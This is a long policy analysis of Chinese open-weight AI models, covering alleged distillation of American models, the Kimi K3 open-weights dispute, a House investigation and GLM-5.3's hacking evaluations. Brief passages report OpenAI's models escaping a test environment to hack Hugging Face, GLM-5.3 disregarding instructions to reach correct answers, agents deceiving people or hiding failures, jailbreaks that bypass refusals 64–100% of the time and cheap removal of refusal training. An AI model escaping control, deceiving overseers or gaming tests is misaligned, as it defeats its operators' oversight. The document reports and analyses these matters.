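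Moonshot told China's *National Business Daily* in July that K3's gains came from original changes to its architecture, not from distillation, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the AI Action Plan, also thinks distillation does not explain K3. A better architecture makes pretraining more efficient, so Moonshot could be right about the architecture and still have used Claude's answers afterwards. Moonshot issued its denial before Anthropic published its account of the forwarded requests.

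### How much did it help?

A rough calculation shows why copying cannot replace pretraining. If Moonshot's exchanges averaged 5,000 tokens, which is a guess, 23 million of them would contain 115 billion tokens. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion, more than a hundred times as many. Answers from a frontier model are far more useful for training, per token, than ordinary web pages, but Moonshot still needed a very capable model before it could make good use of those answers.

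The best evidence that copying helps is a November Reuters report, carried by The Business Times, that American safeguards against it had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 that month, and one source said the safeguards were partly responsible for the delay. Another source said Moonshot had begun distilling Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become so difficult to use.

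The sources are unnamed, and the companies were also losing access to chips. Still, a company would not look for new models to copy if copying did not help it. Meanwhile, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model, so the safeguards had not stopped its progress. Moonshot expected chip restrictions to do more damage. If it lost all its overseas computing power, it expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer.

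On 20 November, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China made the stronger claim that "much of" China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Their report has a classified annex, so they may know more than outsiders. But Just Security, which supports sanctions, acknowledged in the spring that the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one Chinese developer. Anthropic's later report gave much better evidence of how the developers copy, but did not measure how much worse their models would be without copying.

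### A useful charge for Anthropic and the White House

If Chinese developers are close behind mainly because they copy American models, the short lag is a security failure, and the remedy is to guard those models better and punish the companies that copy them. If they are close behind because they have good engineers and methods of their own, sanctions can still raise their costs, but there is less reason to expect the lag to grow.

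The charge of copying also helps supporters of chip controls explain why Chinese models kept improving after 2022. Anthropic argued in February that this progress depended partly on American models, and that people were wrong to take it as proof that the controls had failed. It added that distillation at scale needs advanced chips, so the controls limit copying too. That last point is only half convincing, because distillation is partly a way around a chip shortage. Training on Claude's answers requires chips, but Claude generates the answers on computers the copier doesn't control, and post-training usually needs much less computing power than pretraining.

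Anthropic and the Trump administration both opposed Chinese distillation of American models, even while they were fighting over other issues. On 10 June Anthropic wrote to the senators about Alibaba. Two days later the Commerce Department's controls forced the company to withdraw Fable 5, which stayed offline for 19 days. In a memorandum also signed in June, Trump told the government to protect frontier models from Chinese distillation and barred AI suppliers from disabling systems the military relies on, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*. In July Kratsios, an administration official, defended Anthropic's property rights in Fable 5.

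The administration and Anthropic wanted different things from the accusation. The administration could use it to explain a Chinese success without conceding that American policy had failed, and as a complaint to take to Beijing. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and stronger protection would help preserve the value of its models. Osmonbekov (2026) wrote in *Fortune* that existing export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation, which is why the company needed help from Washington. Some critics quoted by *Hürriyet Daily News* thought Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to save themselves from cheaper rivals.

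China's commerce ministry called the American threats "AI hegemonism", according to AsiaOne's *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026). A paper from Fudan University in Shanghai similarly treats the accusation of copying as a new form of technology control, driven by American unease about China's open models.

A more awkward reply for the American companies is that they also trained on other people's work without asking. Fortune (2026) reported this kind of reaction to Anthropic's February statement and asked how to distinguish fraud from standard industry practice. Anthropic is easy to criticize on this point because in 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites.

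The comparison weakens Anthropic's claim to have been uniquely wronged. A novelist whose book helped train Claude can reasonably ask why Claude's answers deserve more protection than the novel. But the comparison does not excuse using stolen credit cards or secretly passing customers' data to another company. It also does not answer the security argument, because a copied model without safeguards is equally dangerous whether or not the original model was trained on pirated books.

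### Sanctions that have not arrived

The main bill against distillation is the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act (H.R. 8283). The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it on 22 April 2026, a week after its introduction. Within 180 days of its passage, the government would have to identify the foreign companies that extract American models and the resellers that help them, and put them on a public list. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List. The president could also freeze their American assets and block transactions with them.

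Supporters hoped to attach the bill to the annual defence act, but it was not among the three export bills that Scott agreed to include on 3 December.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions in July, after Kratsios accused Moonshot, and China threatened countermeasures. Four months later, the two House committees were still recommending that Washington penalize companies that extract American models.

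The Entity List alone would probably not stop distillation. Commerce had put Zhipu on it in January 2025, more than a year before the company's campaign against Claude. A developer that uses false accounts is already hiding who it is, so a listing does little to stop it. Uren (2026) doubted in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* that the United States could stop the practice.

American developers could help one another by sharing the signs of a false account as soon as they spot one. They have been slow to do so, partly because they are unsure what antitrust law lets competitors share. A Just Security article calls for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to settle this with formal guidance, as they did for cybersecurity in 2014.

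Blocking all transactions with a developer would hurt it more, but would also raise hard questions for Americans who had built products on its open-weight models. Cloud companies have already objected to the work of checking their customers.

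## Why did Kimi K3 split the industry and the administration over open weights?

Kimi K3 set American companies that sell AI models against those that buy them. A cheap model that anyone can download takes customers from OpenAI and Anthropic but saves money for the start-ups and app makers that use it. The competitiveness camp wanted American AI firms to win, but after K3 it had to decide which ones. The Trump administration wanted to limit China's influence without regulating American business, but could not easily do both. By late November 2026 it had threatened sanctions and discussed several restrictions, but had done little beyond barring DeepSeek from its own agencies.

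### Eleven days in July

Moonshot first offered K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July (Feng 2026, *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*). Most of the dispute took place between those dates, before anyone could download the model. K3 cost about a third as much as the leading American models, and demand was so high that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) wrote that K3 had compressed "a year’s worth of unresolved AI policy debate" into one news cycle.

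Masnick (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the administration was considering banning or limiting open-weight models. Masnick opposed the idea and thought its supporters were reusing the arguments for banning TikTok. On 21 July Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation, a day before Kratsios made his accusation against Moonshot.

Dean Ball, who had left the White House and was now a policy leader at OpenAI, expected the government to impose "large amounts of regulatory risk" on companies that used Chinese models, rather than formally ban the models. It would do this by having every agency issue "soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). A company's lawyers might then reject K3 to avoid trouble later, even if using it was allowed. Such guidance would also be hard to challenge in court, since there would be no rule to strike down.

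It is unclear whether Ball was predicting this policy or recommending it. Newcomer's *High-Stakes Battle Over China Policy & Open Source AI*, an account sympathetic to K3's users, left the question open. Semafor described Ball as pushing the White House to stop American companies from using K3. David Sacks, who had also left the administration by then, said the "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" was "completely unacceptable".

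More than 200 start-ups and investors, including leaders from Y Combinator, Replit and Yelp, quickly began forming a trade association called the Little Tech Alliance, according to Newcomer. They first sent letters to the administration opposing any ban on Chinese models.

Nvidia then published an open letter defending open weights, and most of the AI industry signed it. The signatories argued that open models create competition among developers, cloud companies and app makers, which lowers prices. They also argued that customers who run a model themselves can control their own data and avoid depending on one supplier. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were not among the original signatories. OpenAI and Google signed a few days later, after people noticed their absence, but Anthropic did not.

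### Why Anthropic stayed out

Anthropic said it opposed a ban on open-weight models but objected to how Chinese developers had improved theirs. It wanted Washington to act against distillation and tighten controls on chips, and it argued that copied models lose the safeguards of the originals.

Masnick replied that Anthropic wanted to ban "everything that makes them good". He sees distillation as learning from someone else's results, not as theft. He also pointed out that Anthropic had never released an open-weight model.

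Masnick is right that Anthropic would benefit if Chinese open models got worse. But "everything" is an exaggeration, because the public evidence does not show that distillation accounts for most of K3's ability. Unlike a ban on open weights, a rule against opening false accounts would let Meta, Nvidia and even Moonshot publish models they had trained without them.

### Restrict, leave alone, subsidise or set a threshold

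China hawks wanted to restrict Chinese models. In April, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the New York Republican who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, began investigating American users of these models. Moolenaar said at the time that the models were shaped by Chinese censors and introduced "hidden vulnerabilities" (Business Standard's *US lawmakers probe Chinese AI firms over exploitation, security risks*). The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) made a stronger argument. If enough companies build on Chinese models, they depend on China for the next version, and the Communist Party gains leverage "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger".

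Many founders dismissed the security argument as cover for commercial interests, because OpenAI and Anthropic would gain customers if Washington restricted their cheapest competitors. Parker Conrad, who runs the software company Rippling, accused politically connected investors of mobilizing "to protect their bag in Anthropic".

Others wanted to leave the market alone. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley said "we need to let the free market work". Semafor's columnist argued that American developers could stay ahead by improving their models and the products around them, and did not deserve to survive if they couldn't. He also pointed out that stopping American companies from using a Chinese model does not stop criminals from using it, so the country still has to strengthen its defences.

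An incident that same week helped this side. OpenAI announced that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. When Hugging Face's security team tried to respond, safeguards against hacking blocked OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from helping, so the team used Z.ai's open-weight GLM instead. A ban on Chinese models could have left Hugging Face without a tool it needed.

The people defending the free market also had money at stake. Baseten and Fireworks, which run open models for other companies, were already earning money from cheap Chinese models, and Microsoft was reportedly adding K3 to its cloud service. Nvidia gains when free models spread.

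A third group wanted the government to help build American open models. Companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap and good enough, so restrictions alone would raise American companies' costs without giving them a better alternative. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warned that the American strategy of betting on frontier models might be losing ground to the cheaper, open alternative. Public money would benefit the companies that already publish American open models, including Nvidia, Meta and Thinking Machines Lab.

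The remaining option was to restrict any open model above a certain level of danger, whoever made it. This suits safety advocates, but Washington could enforce such a limit on Meta far more easily than on Moonshot, so Chinese developers might publish the only strong open models. The limit would also have little effect on Anthropic, which keeps its models closed. Anthropic and OpenAI favoured a global body to regulate AI risks, and some of their critics feared that the two companies would use it to entrench their position.

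### Who changed sides

The dispute divided people who had recently worked together. Kratsios, Sacks and Marco Rubio had signed the introduction to the 2025 AI Action Plan, which supported open models and which Ball had helped write. A year later, Kratsios accused the maker of the best open model of theft, and Sacks attacked Ball. Rubio, as Secretary of State, told diplomats to "tone down" talk of an "AI kill switch" against non-American models.

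The competitiveness camp had been fairly united against AI regulation because both model developers and their customers disliked it. Chinese open models hurt the developers but helped the customers, so the two groups no longer wanted the same thing. Start-ups with no particular sympathy for China ended up defending Chinese companies' products.

OpenAI's position shifted during the dispute. Ball's remarks had associated it with restricting open weights, but it then signed Nvidia's letter, which at least formally committed it to openness. Because it signed only after days of criticism, the signature is weak evidence of what OpenAI would support in private.

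### How widely Americans use Chinese models

OpenRouter is an American service that passes customers' requests to whichever AI model they choose. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that in August 2026, 60% of the tokens requested from the United States on OpenRouter went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. In October, the three most popular models on the service were all Chinese.

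OpenRouter's figures do not show that Chinese models have more than half of the American market. OpenRouter's customers want to switch easily between models, so they are probably more willing than most to try a cheap one. The figures also leave out requests that large companies send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic under contract.

Open models' share of tokens can also overstate their share of spending. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones. If open models cost a tenth as much as closed ones on average, 60% of tokens would account for only about 13% of spending.

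But the OpenRouter figure could also understate the spread of Chinese models, because it leaves out everyone who downloads a model and runs it privately. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year on the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Download counts are also an imperfect measure of use, since one company might download a model once and use it for millions of customers while another never runs it.

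Three companies described their use in detail to the House committees.

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb said that closed models offered "limited flexibility", whereas it could adapt open ones as it liked. It also said its AI work ran "overwhelmingly on U.S.-origin models", according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. That statement can be consistent with its use of Qwen if customer support is a small part of its total use of AI.

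Cursor, a popular programming tool, used a Chinese model without customers knowing. Its maker, Anysphere, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The public found out only when an independent developer identified the underlying model.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 on computing and operating costs for each. It told the committees that replacing one of them, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but it could stop using most of the others almost immediately.

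DoorDash also said it treats everything a model produces as untrusted and uses cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) to check that model files are genuine. Hashes can reveal whether someone altered a file after its release, but not whether the developer built a flaw into the model during training. To protect against such flaws, DoorDash relies on its other safeguards, which limit what a bad answer can do.

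The government was using a Chinese model too. In September Reuters reported that a federal website was using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations, although the FBI had accused Alibaba of copying Anthropic's technology.

### Why a ban would be difficult

A ban would be hard to enforce because, once Moonshot had published K3's weights, anyone could copy them, rename them or build them into another product. Composer 2 shows how difficult it could be for an inspector to recognise the result. Washington could order American websites to remove the weights and cloud companies to stop running them. That would deter large businesses from using K3 but do much less to stop a determined individual.

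Sanctions on Moonshot would mainly stop Americans from doing business with it. But Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had never paid a Chinese model developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. It is less clear that sanctions would apply to a company that had downloaded a free model before they took effect.

Trump ran into the legal problem in 2020, when he tried to ban TikTok under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president block transactions with foreigners in an emergency. The Act does not let him restrict the exchange of "informational materials", and judges halted the ban partly for that reason. A company could argue that published weights are informational materials too, and that the First Amendment protects them, since American courts have sometimes treated computer code as speech.

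Congress could make a ban easier to defend by passing a specific law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025. But the law targeted a foreign-controlled app that collected Americans' data. Those concerns do not apply to a copy of Qwen on an American server, so the government would need another justification.

The closest precedent is probably the Commerce Department's 2024 action against Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company. The department used its powers over risky foreign technology to stop Kaspersky from selling or updating its software in the United States. It did not punish people who kept using the software, but the software became less useful without updates. A downloaded AI model keeps working without updates, although it falls behind newer ones.

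The government has much more freedom over its own purchases. In October it published a Department of Homeland Security order barring DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies' systems.

In November the Treasury and Kratsios's office discussed a milder measure that would require private companies using Chinese models to say so on their websites. According to Hindustan Times, officials hoped this would discourage companies from using the models without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support. Disclosure would at least let customers of a product like Cursor know whether it used Chinese models.

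Uncertainty may already be having the effect Ball described. Cursor told the House committees it would "explore phasing out" Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk", according to Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor*. No rule required Cursor to do so. But SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August and makes its own Grok models, so Cursor also has a commercial reason to switch.

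### The House investigation

Moolenaar and Garbarino published the results of their investigation on 20 November in a 50-page report with a classified annex. They had written to Airbnb and Anysphere in April and to DoorDash in July. Their committees reviewed documents and answers from all three companies, received classified briefings, and spoke privately with officials, academics and people in industry. They also consulted frontier AI developers, some of which compete with the Chinese companies.

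According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees wanted to know where the models came from, how their developers had trained them and how American companies obtained them. The committees called their three case studies "illustrative, not exhaustive". The cases are good evidence of why companies choose Chinese models, but three are too few to show how common that choice is.

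The report has five main findings:

1. Chinese open-weight models are already in wide use across the American economy, and much of that use is hard to track.
2. Companies adopt them because they are cheap, adaptable and close to the frontier, and no American open-weight model competes on both price and performance.
3. Much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and American companies also help supply training data.
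4. Beijing promotes open weights deliberately to make other countries depend on Chinese AI, and Chinese developers have begun to charge for it.
5. The risks are growing as the models become more capable, and ordinary tests may miss some of them.

The second finding is well supported. All three companies gave similar reasons for their choices, and the best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese ones. On the sale of training data, the committees cited a *Forbes* report that American data companies earn about $500 million a year from Chinese developers.

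The committees had some direct evidence for the fourth finding. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy described a strategy of cheap exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". State investment funds support Chinese developers, who lose money on their models. Some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, so the models may not stay free.

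The chairmen compared this to the spread of cheap equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE through rural American phone networks. Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment, a response the chairmen said came "far too late".

The Huawei comparison fits DoorDash's answers badly. DoorDash could stop using most of its Chinese models almost at once, whereas a phone company has to send workers to replace equipment on its towers. If Chinese developers charge more for their next models or withhold them, an American company can keep the one it has or look for another supplier. The comparison works better for products such as Composer 2, where the buyer does not know that there is a Chinese model to replace.

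The investigation also weakened one of Moolenaar's original charges. In April he warned that Chinese companies could hand over data they collected from Airbnb and Anysphere. In November the committees accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data directly to China.

### Is the account of the risks too vague?

Uren largely supported the committees' proposals but thought the committees were "a bit handwavy" about the danger of using Chinese models. They warned that the risks were increasing and that ordinary security tests might miss them. He pointed out that the same could be said of any AI system and that companies should take precautions wherever a model comes from.

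The criticism is mostly fair. The committees cited one specific problem: research found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. That could matter to Cursor's customers, but it matters much less to an Airbnb guest asking for a refund.

Some of the committees' other evidence concerns different risks. They found that the Chinese military wanted DeepSeek for a cyber training facility, and noted that American companies used some of the same families of models. This shows that the military finds the models useful, but not that they would harm a delivery company. The committees' most alarming evidence was about the hacking abilities of Zhipu's newest model. An attacker can download that model whether or not DoorDash uses it, so restricting American businesses would not remove the danger.

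### Twelve recommendations

The chairmen made twelve recommendations, grouped under building an American alternative, knowing which models are running, strengthening defences, penalising illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. They included proposals to:

- launch a national initiative to develop American open-weight models
- create a standard for tracing where models come from
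- introduce an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product
- evaluate Chinese models systematically
- bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with a narrow process for exceptions
- remove them from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure
- stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on them
- scrutinise American companies that sell training data to Chinese developers

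The proposed federal ban would go well beyond the order against DeepSeek, because it would cover models from every Chinese developer and apply to contractors. A contractor would have to know whether a tool like Cursor contained a Chinese model, so the ban would depend on better records of what AI products contain.

These measures would still let Airbnb use Qwen to answer its guests. By July, the chairmen had moved towards a narrower approach. They told DoorDash that companies had practical reasons to choose Chinese models and that Washington should apply "appropriately tailored safeguards" in sensitive uses (House Committee on Homeland Security). But Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish think tank, said companies would always ignore security "in pursuit of a lower front end cost" (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*).

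### Paying for an American alternative

The idea of improving American open models had the broadest support. Gurley wanted American companies to invest more in them, and the administration already supported them in principle. In early September 2026, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

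Promotion alone is unlikely to be enough. Meta, Nvidia, Thinking Machines Lab and Reflection AI already publish open-weight models, but Uren judged that American models were not as good as the Chinese ones. Developers have little reason to spend billions of dollars on a frontier model and let everyone download it for free.

The House chairmen proposed to change this by giving qualified developers access to public computing power and shared testing facilities. Federal agencies would buy services built on the resulting models, so developers could count on some revenue. The chairmen also suggested a competition like those run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

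The chairmen's most awkward proposal was to give American open-weight developers "lawful access" to frontier models for training. In effect, this would allow them to do what Moonshot is accused of doing without permission. The chairmen could defend the distinction because they had complained about fraud and theft. But OpenAI and Anthropic would have to help create free competitors to their own products, and Uren expected their lobbyists to be furious.

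An American open model would help companies that want to avoid depending on China, but it would not solve the problem that worries safety advocates. If it matched the best Chinese models, criminals could download it too, and Chinese developers could study it, modify it and train their next models on its outputs.

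## What changes when a freely downloadable Chinese model is dangerous?

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model from general release because it was too good at hacking. By the end of August, anyone could download a Chinese model that did almost as well on one of the same tests. Withholding the model therefore gave defenders a head start of less than five months. That was long enough to find thousands of software flaws, though probably not to fix them everywhere. The Chinese model's release greatly weakened the case for restricting American models of the same strength, but not the case for restricting stronger ones.

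### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A developer can ban someone who misuses a hosted model but not someone who has downloaded it, as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) noted about Z.ai's GLM-5.2. It also never sees what people who run a downloaded copy ask the model, so it cannot warn a victim. The developer may publish a safer version later, but an attacker can keep using the old one.

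Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who has the weights can remove that training. The House Homeland Security Committee estimated the cost of doing this to Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, at a few thousand dollars of computing power.

Copies of a downloadable model last indefinitely, but the danger from any one model should fade. A hacking model is useful only while there are flaws it can exploit, and people gradually fix the flaws in their software. Much of the policy dispute is about who should have the strongest models while those fixes are being made.

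### Anthropic's restriction, then Washington's

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on sale, as Chmura (2026) recounts in *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*. The company described it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish on its own. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to selected organisations that protect important software, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Anthropic expected other developers to catch up quickly and wanted defenders to have the ability first.

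In June the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which blocked foreigners from using them. In response, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 worldwide for 19 days, restoring access after the government lifted the controls.

After years of using export controls to keep American chips out of China, Washington was now using them to keep an American company's product from the rest of the world. The Trump administration had repealed Biden's reporting rules partly because it considered them a burden, yet it imposed far stricter controls on one developer.

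The episode was a small test of the race argument. South China Morning Post's *How Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown could help China's Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reported that the suspension worried foreign customers about relying on American AI and gave Chinese developers an opening. Alibaba, which owns the newspaper, is one of those developers. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the suspension began. CAISI judged it about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December, so the controls denied foreigners something they could not get from China. But a company that had lost its supplier overnight had a reason to prefer a weaker model that nobody could switch off. Nineteen days is too short to tell how many companies moved.

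### How dangerous is GLM-5.3?

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the permissive MIT licence.

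Several groups have since tested the model's hacking ability.

| Tester | What it measured | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome, 410 attempts | 50 | Mythos Preview: 56 |
| Anthropic | Taking control of a running program, 100 tasks | 4 | GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: 0 |
| Irregular | Multi-stage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10 on a similar but not identical set |
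| CAISI | Hacking ability overall | about four months behind | leading American models |
| Japan's AI Safety Institute | Writing exploits | more than double | Z.ai's previous model |

Anthropic published its results on 29 September in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The Chrome test was ExploitBench, which has 41 flaws, so 410 attempts is ten per flaw. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) gives the counts of 50 and 56, a difference that could easily be chance. In July, Kimi K3 had never managed to run code of its choice on the same benchmark.

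Anthropic also tested how well GLM-5.3 refused to help attackers. Simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude. After the researchers altered the model itself to weaken its refusals, it could still do most of its normal work.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and the comparison of safeguards favors Anthropic's own product. But CAISI doesn't sell a competing product, and on 17 September it had already called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports CAISI's estimate of a four-month lag. The Japanese result, published on 30 October, comes from the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026).

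GLM-5.3 looks less impressive in tests by Irregular, an AI security company. The 13 scenarios draw on real incidents and require a model to choose a route into a network, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover when something fails. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular first saw this kind of progress in GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so on that measure GLM-5.3 looks closer to eight months behind.

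Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill may also be memory. In another test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Remembering code from training helped the model in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. A model that remembers the original code can spot a planted change, but its memory is less help in finding a flaw that was always there. Irregular saw the same behaviour in closed models, so this is more a reason to distrust high scores in general than to think GLM-5.3 is further behind.

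The House chairmen concluded from GLM-5.3 that Washington could no longer assume Chinese models were "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. CAISI's figure supports that conclusion, but Irregular's results and Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag do not.

GLM-5.3 could also cause trouble for people who use it honestly. Irregular told the model not to reproduce code from memory, and it repeatedly did so anyway to get the right answer. According to The Straits Times, Reuters has counted at least 20 studies and evaluations in which Chinese-powered AI agents deceived people, hid failures or tried to get around restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any of these agents had escaped its operators' control, whereas agents at American companies had. If a hosted model behaves badly, its developer can replace it for everyone at once, but each user of an open-weight model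 has to hear about the problem and act on it.

### The South Korean banks

Evidence from real attacks is thinner. The House chairmen wrote in November that several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions had been breached within days of each other in late September and early October. Citing public reports, they said the attacker had used a Chinese open-source tool, built for testing a network's defences, that ran on a DeepSeek model.

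If those reports are right, the attacker did not need GLM-5.3. That fits Saxe's argument in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that a good model criminals can run privately matters more than a better one they cannot access. He argues that most criminal hacking isn't limited by any single difficult task, so a model that helps a little with many tasks could change it a great deal.

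The case is still weak evidence about how much AI helps attackers. Criminals broke into banks long before they had language models, and the use of an AI tool does not show that the attack would have failed without it.

### Did American models teach Z.ai?

In early September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). It concerns copying rather than hacking, but it affects what Washington can do about dangerous open models. If Chinese models get their abilities from American ones, guarding the American models would delay the next model like GLM-5.3.

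The agencies accused six developers, including Z.ai, of extracting billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They called distillation the "critical core" of these companies' work. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 to improve its models' reasoning.

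The advisory also backs Michael Kratsios's disputed charge that Moonshot used Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, saying that Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data for that purpose. A statement from three agencies with access to intelligence carries more weight than a social media post. But the claim fits poorly with Anthropic's own account, in which Moonshot mostly used Opus.

At least one part of the advisory is careless. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek allegedly copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek had published both models by January 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 that August, so GPT-5 could have helped only with later updates. This error is a reason not to accept "critical core" on the agencies' word, though it does not show that the wider accusation is false.

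The agencies advised American developers to share intelligence with one another, watch for accounts that run around the clock, and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected copiers. Providers can also switch suspected copiers to a weaker model without telling them. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would get worse answers and not know why.

Withholding Mythos Preview could not have prevented all of this, because the two models the agencies name as Z.ai's sources, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, were ordinary commercial products. Anthropic's experiments suggest that copying even these models' ordinary reasoning could improve another model's hacking. To prevent such copying, American companies would have to protect the models they sell as well as the few they withhold.

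### If an equal model is already free

If a criminal can download a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview, keeping Mythos Preview off the market does little to stop that criminal and denies a useful tool to defenders without special access. People who favour looser rules can accept every warning about GLM-5.3 and still reach this conclusion, because they judge an American model by how much danger it *adds* to what is already available.

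Z.ai made a version of this argument when it launched GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen reported the company's view that advanced defensive tools should also be available to developers of open-source software and small security teams, not controlled by a few companies with closed models. Z.ai had a product to promote, but a recent example supported its argument. In July, Hugging Face's security team turned to GLM-5.2 while dealing with the break-in by OpenAI's agents, because American models refused to help.

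Those refusals are hard to avoid. Defenders and attackers often ask the same questions, so a safeguard strict enough to stop attackers will sometimes stop defenders too. OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this by letting organisations register for access to their most capable hacking models. Registration works for a bank with a security department, but less well for someone who maintains widely used free software alone and discovers an attack on a Sunday.

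A reported plan would turn the argument into policy by easing the rules for American models no stronger than the best Chinese open ones. This would appeal to the competitiveness camp because American companies would never face limits on capabilities that free Chinese models already had. Safety advocates could accept part of the plan because it would still allow limits on stronger models.

"No stronger" is hard to define. GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, but its lag behind the leading American models ranges from about four months to perhaps eight, depending on the test. Companies would lobby for whichever test the Chinese model did best on. The limit would also rise every time a Chinese developer published a better model, so Z.ai or Moonshot would in effect decide when an American company could drop its precautions.

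### What did the head start buy?

The opposite conclusion rests on the months between April and August. Had Anthropic put Mythos Preview on general sale in April, attackers could have tried to misuse it as soon as defenders could use it. Instead, selected defenders had it to themselves until a comparable model became freely downloadable. On this view, a rule that makes the leading developer wait is more valuable the longer rivals take to catch up, provided that someone uses the time to repair software.

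This gives safety advocates a practical reason to care about chip controls and distillation, because anything that lengthens the lag gives defenders more time. The British AI Security Institute reported in July that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed and warned that defenders would have less time to prepare, according to The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

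The 10,000 vulnerabilities found through Project Glasswing are the best evidence that the time was useful. But each flaw still has to be fixed, and the fix protects only those who install it. In April, Chmura expected attacks on known but unrepaired flaws to increase.

In one test, Anthropic's researchers gave the small version of GLM-5.3 public information about a recently disclosed flaw in Chrome and another known flaw. The model produced a working exploit after eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and at a cost of $20.40. Someone whose browser had updated itself was presumably safe, but a hospital that tests each update for weeks before installing it would have been exposed. A head start of a few months is therefore most useful to the organisations that repair their systems fastest, which are probably not the ones most at risk.

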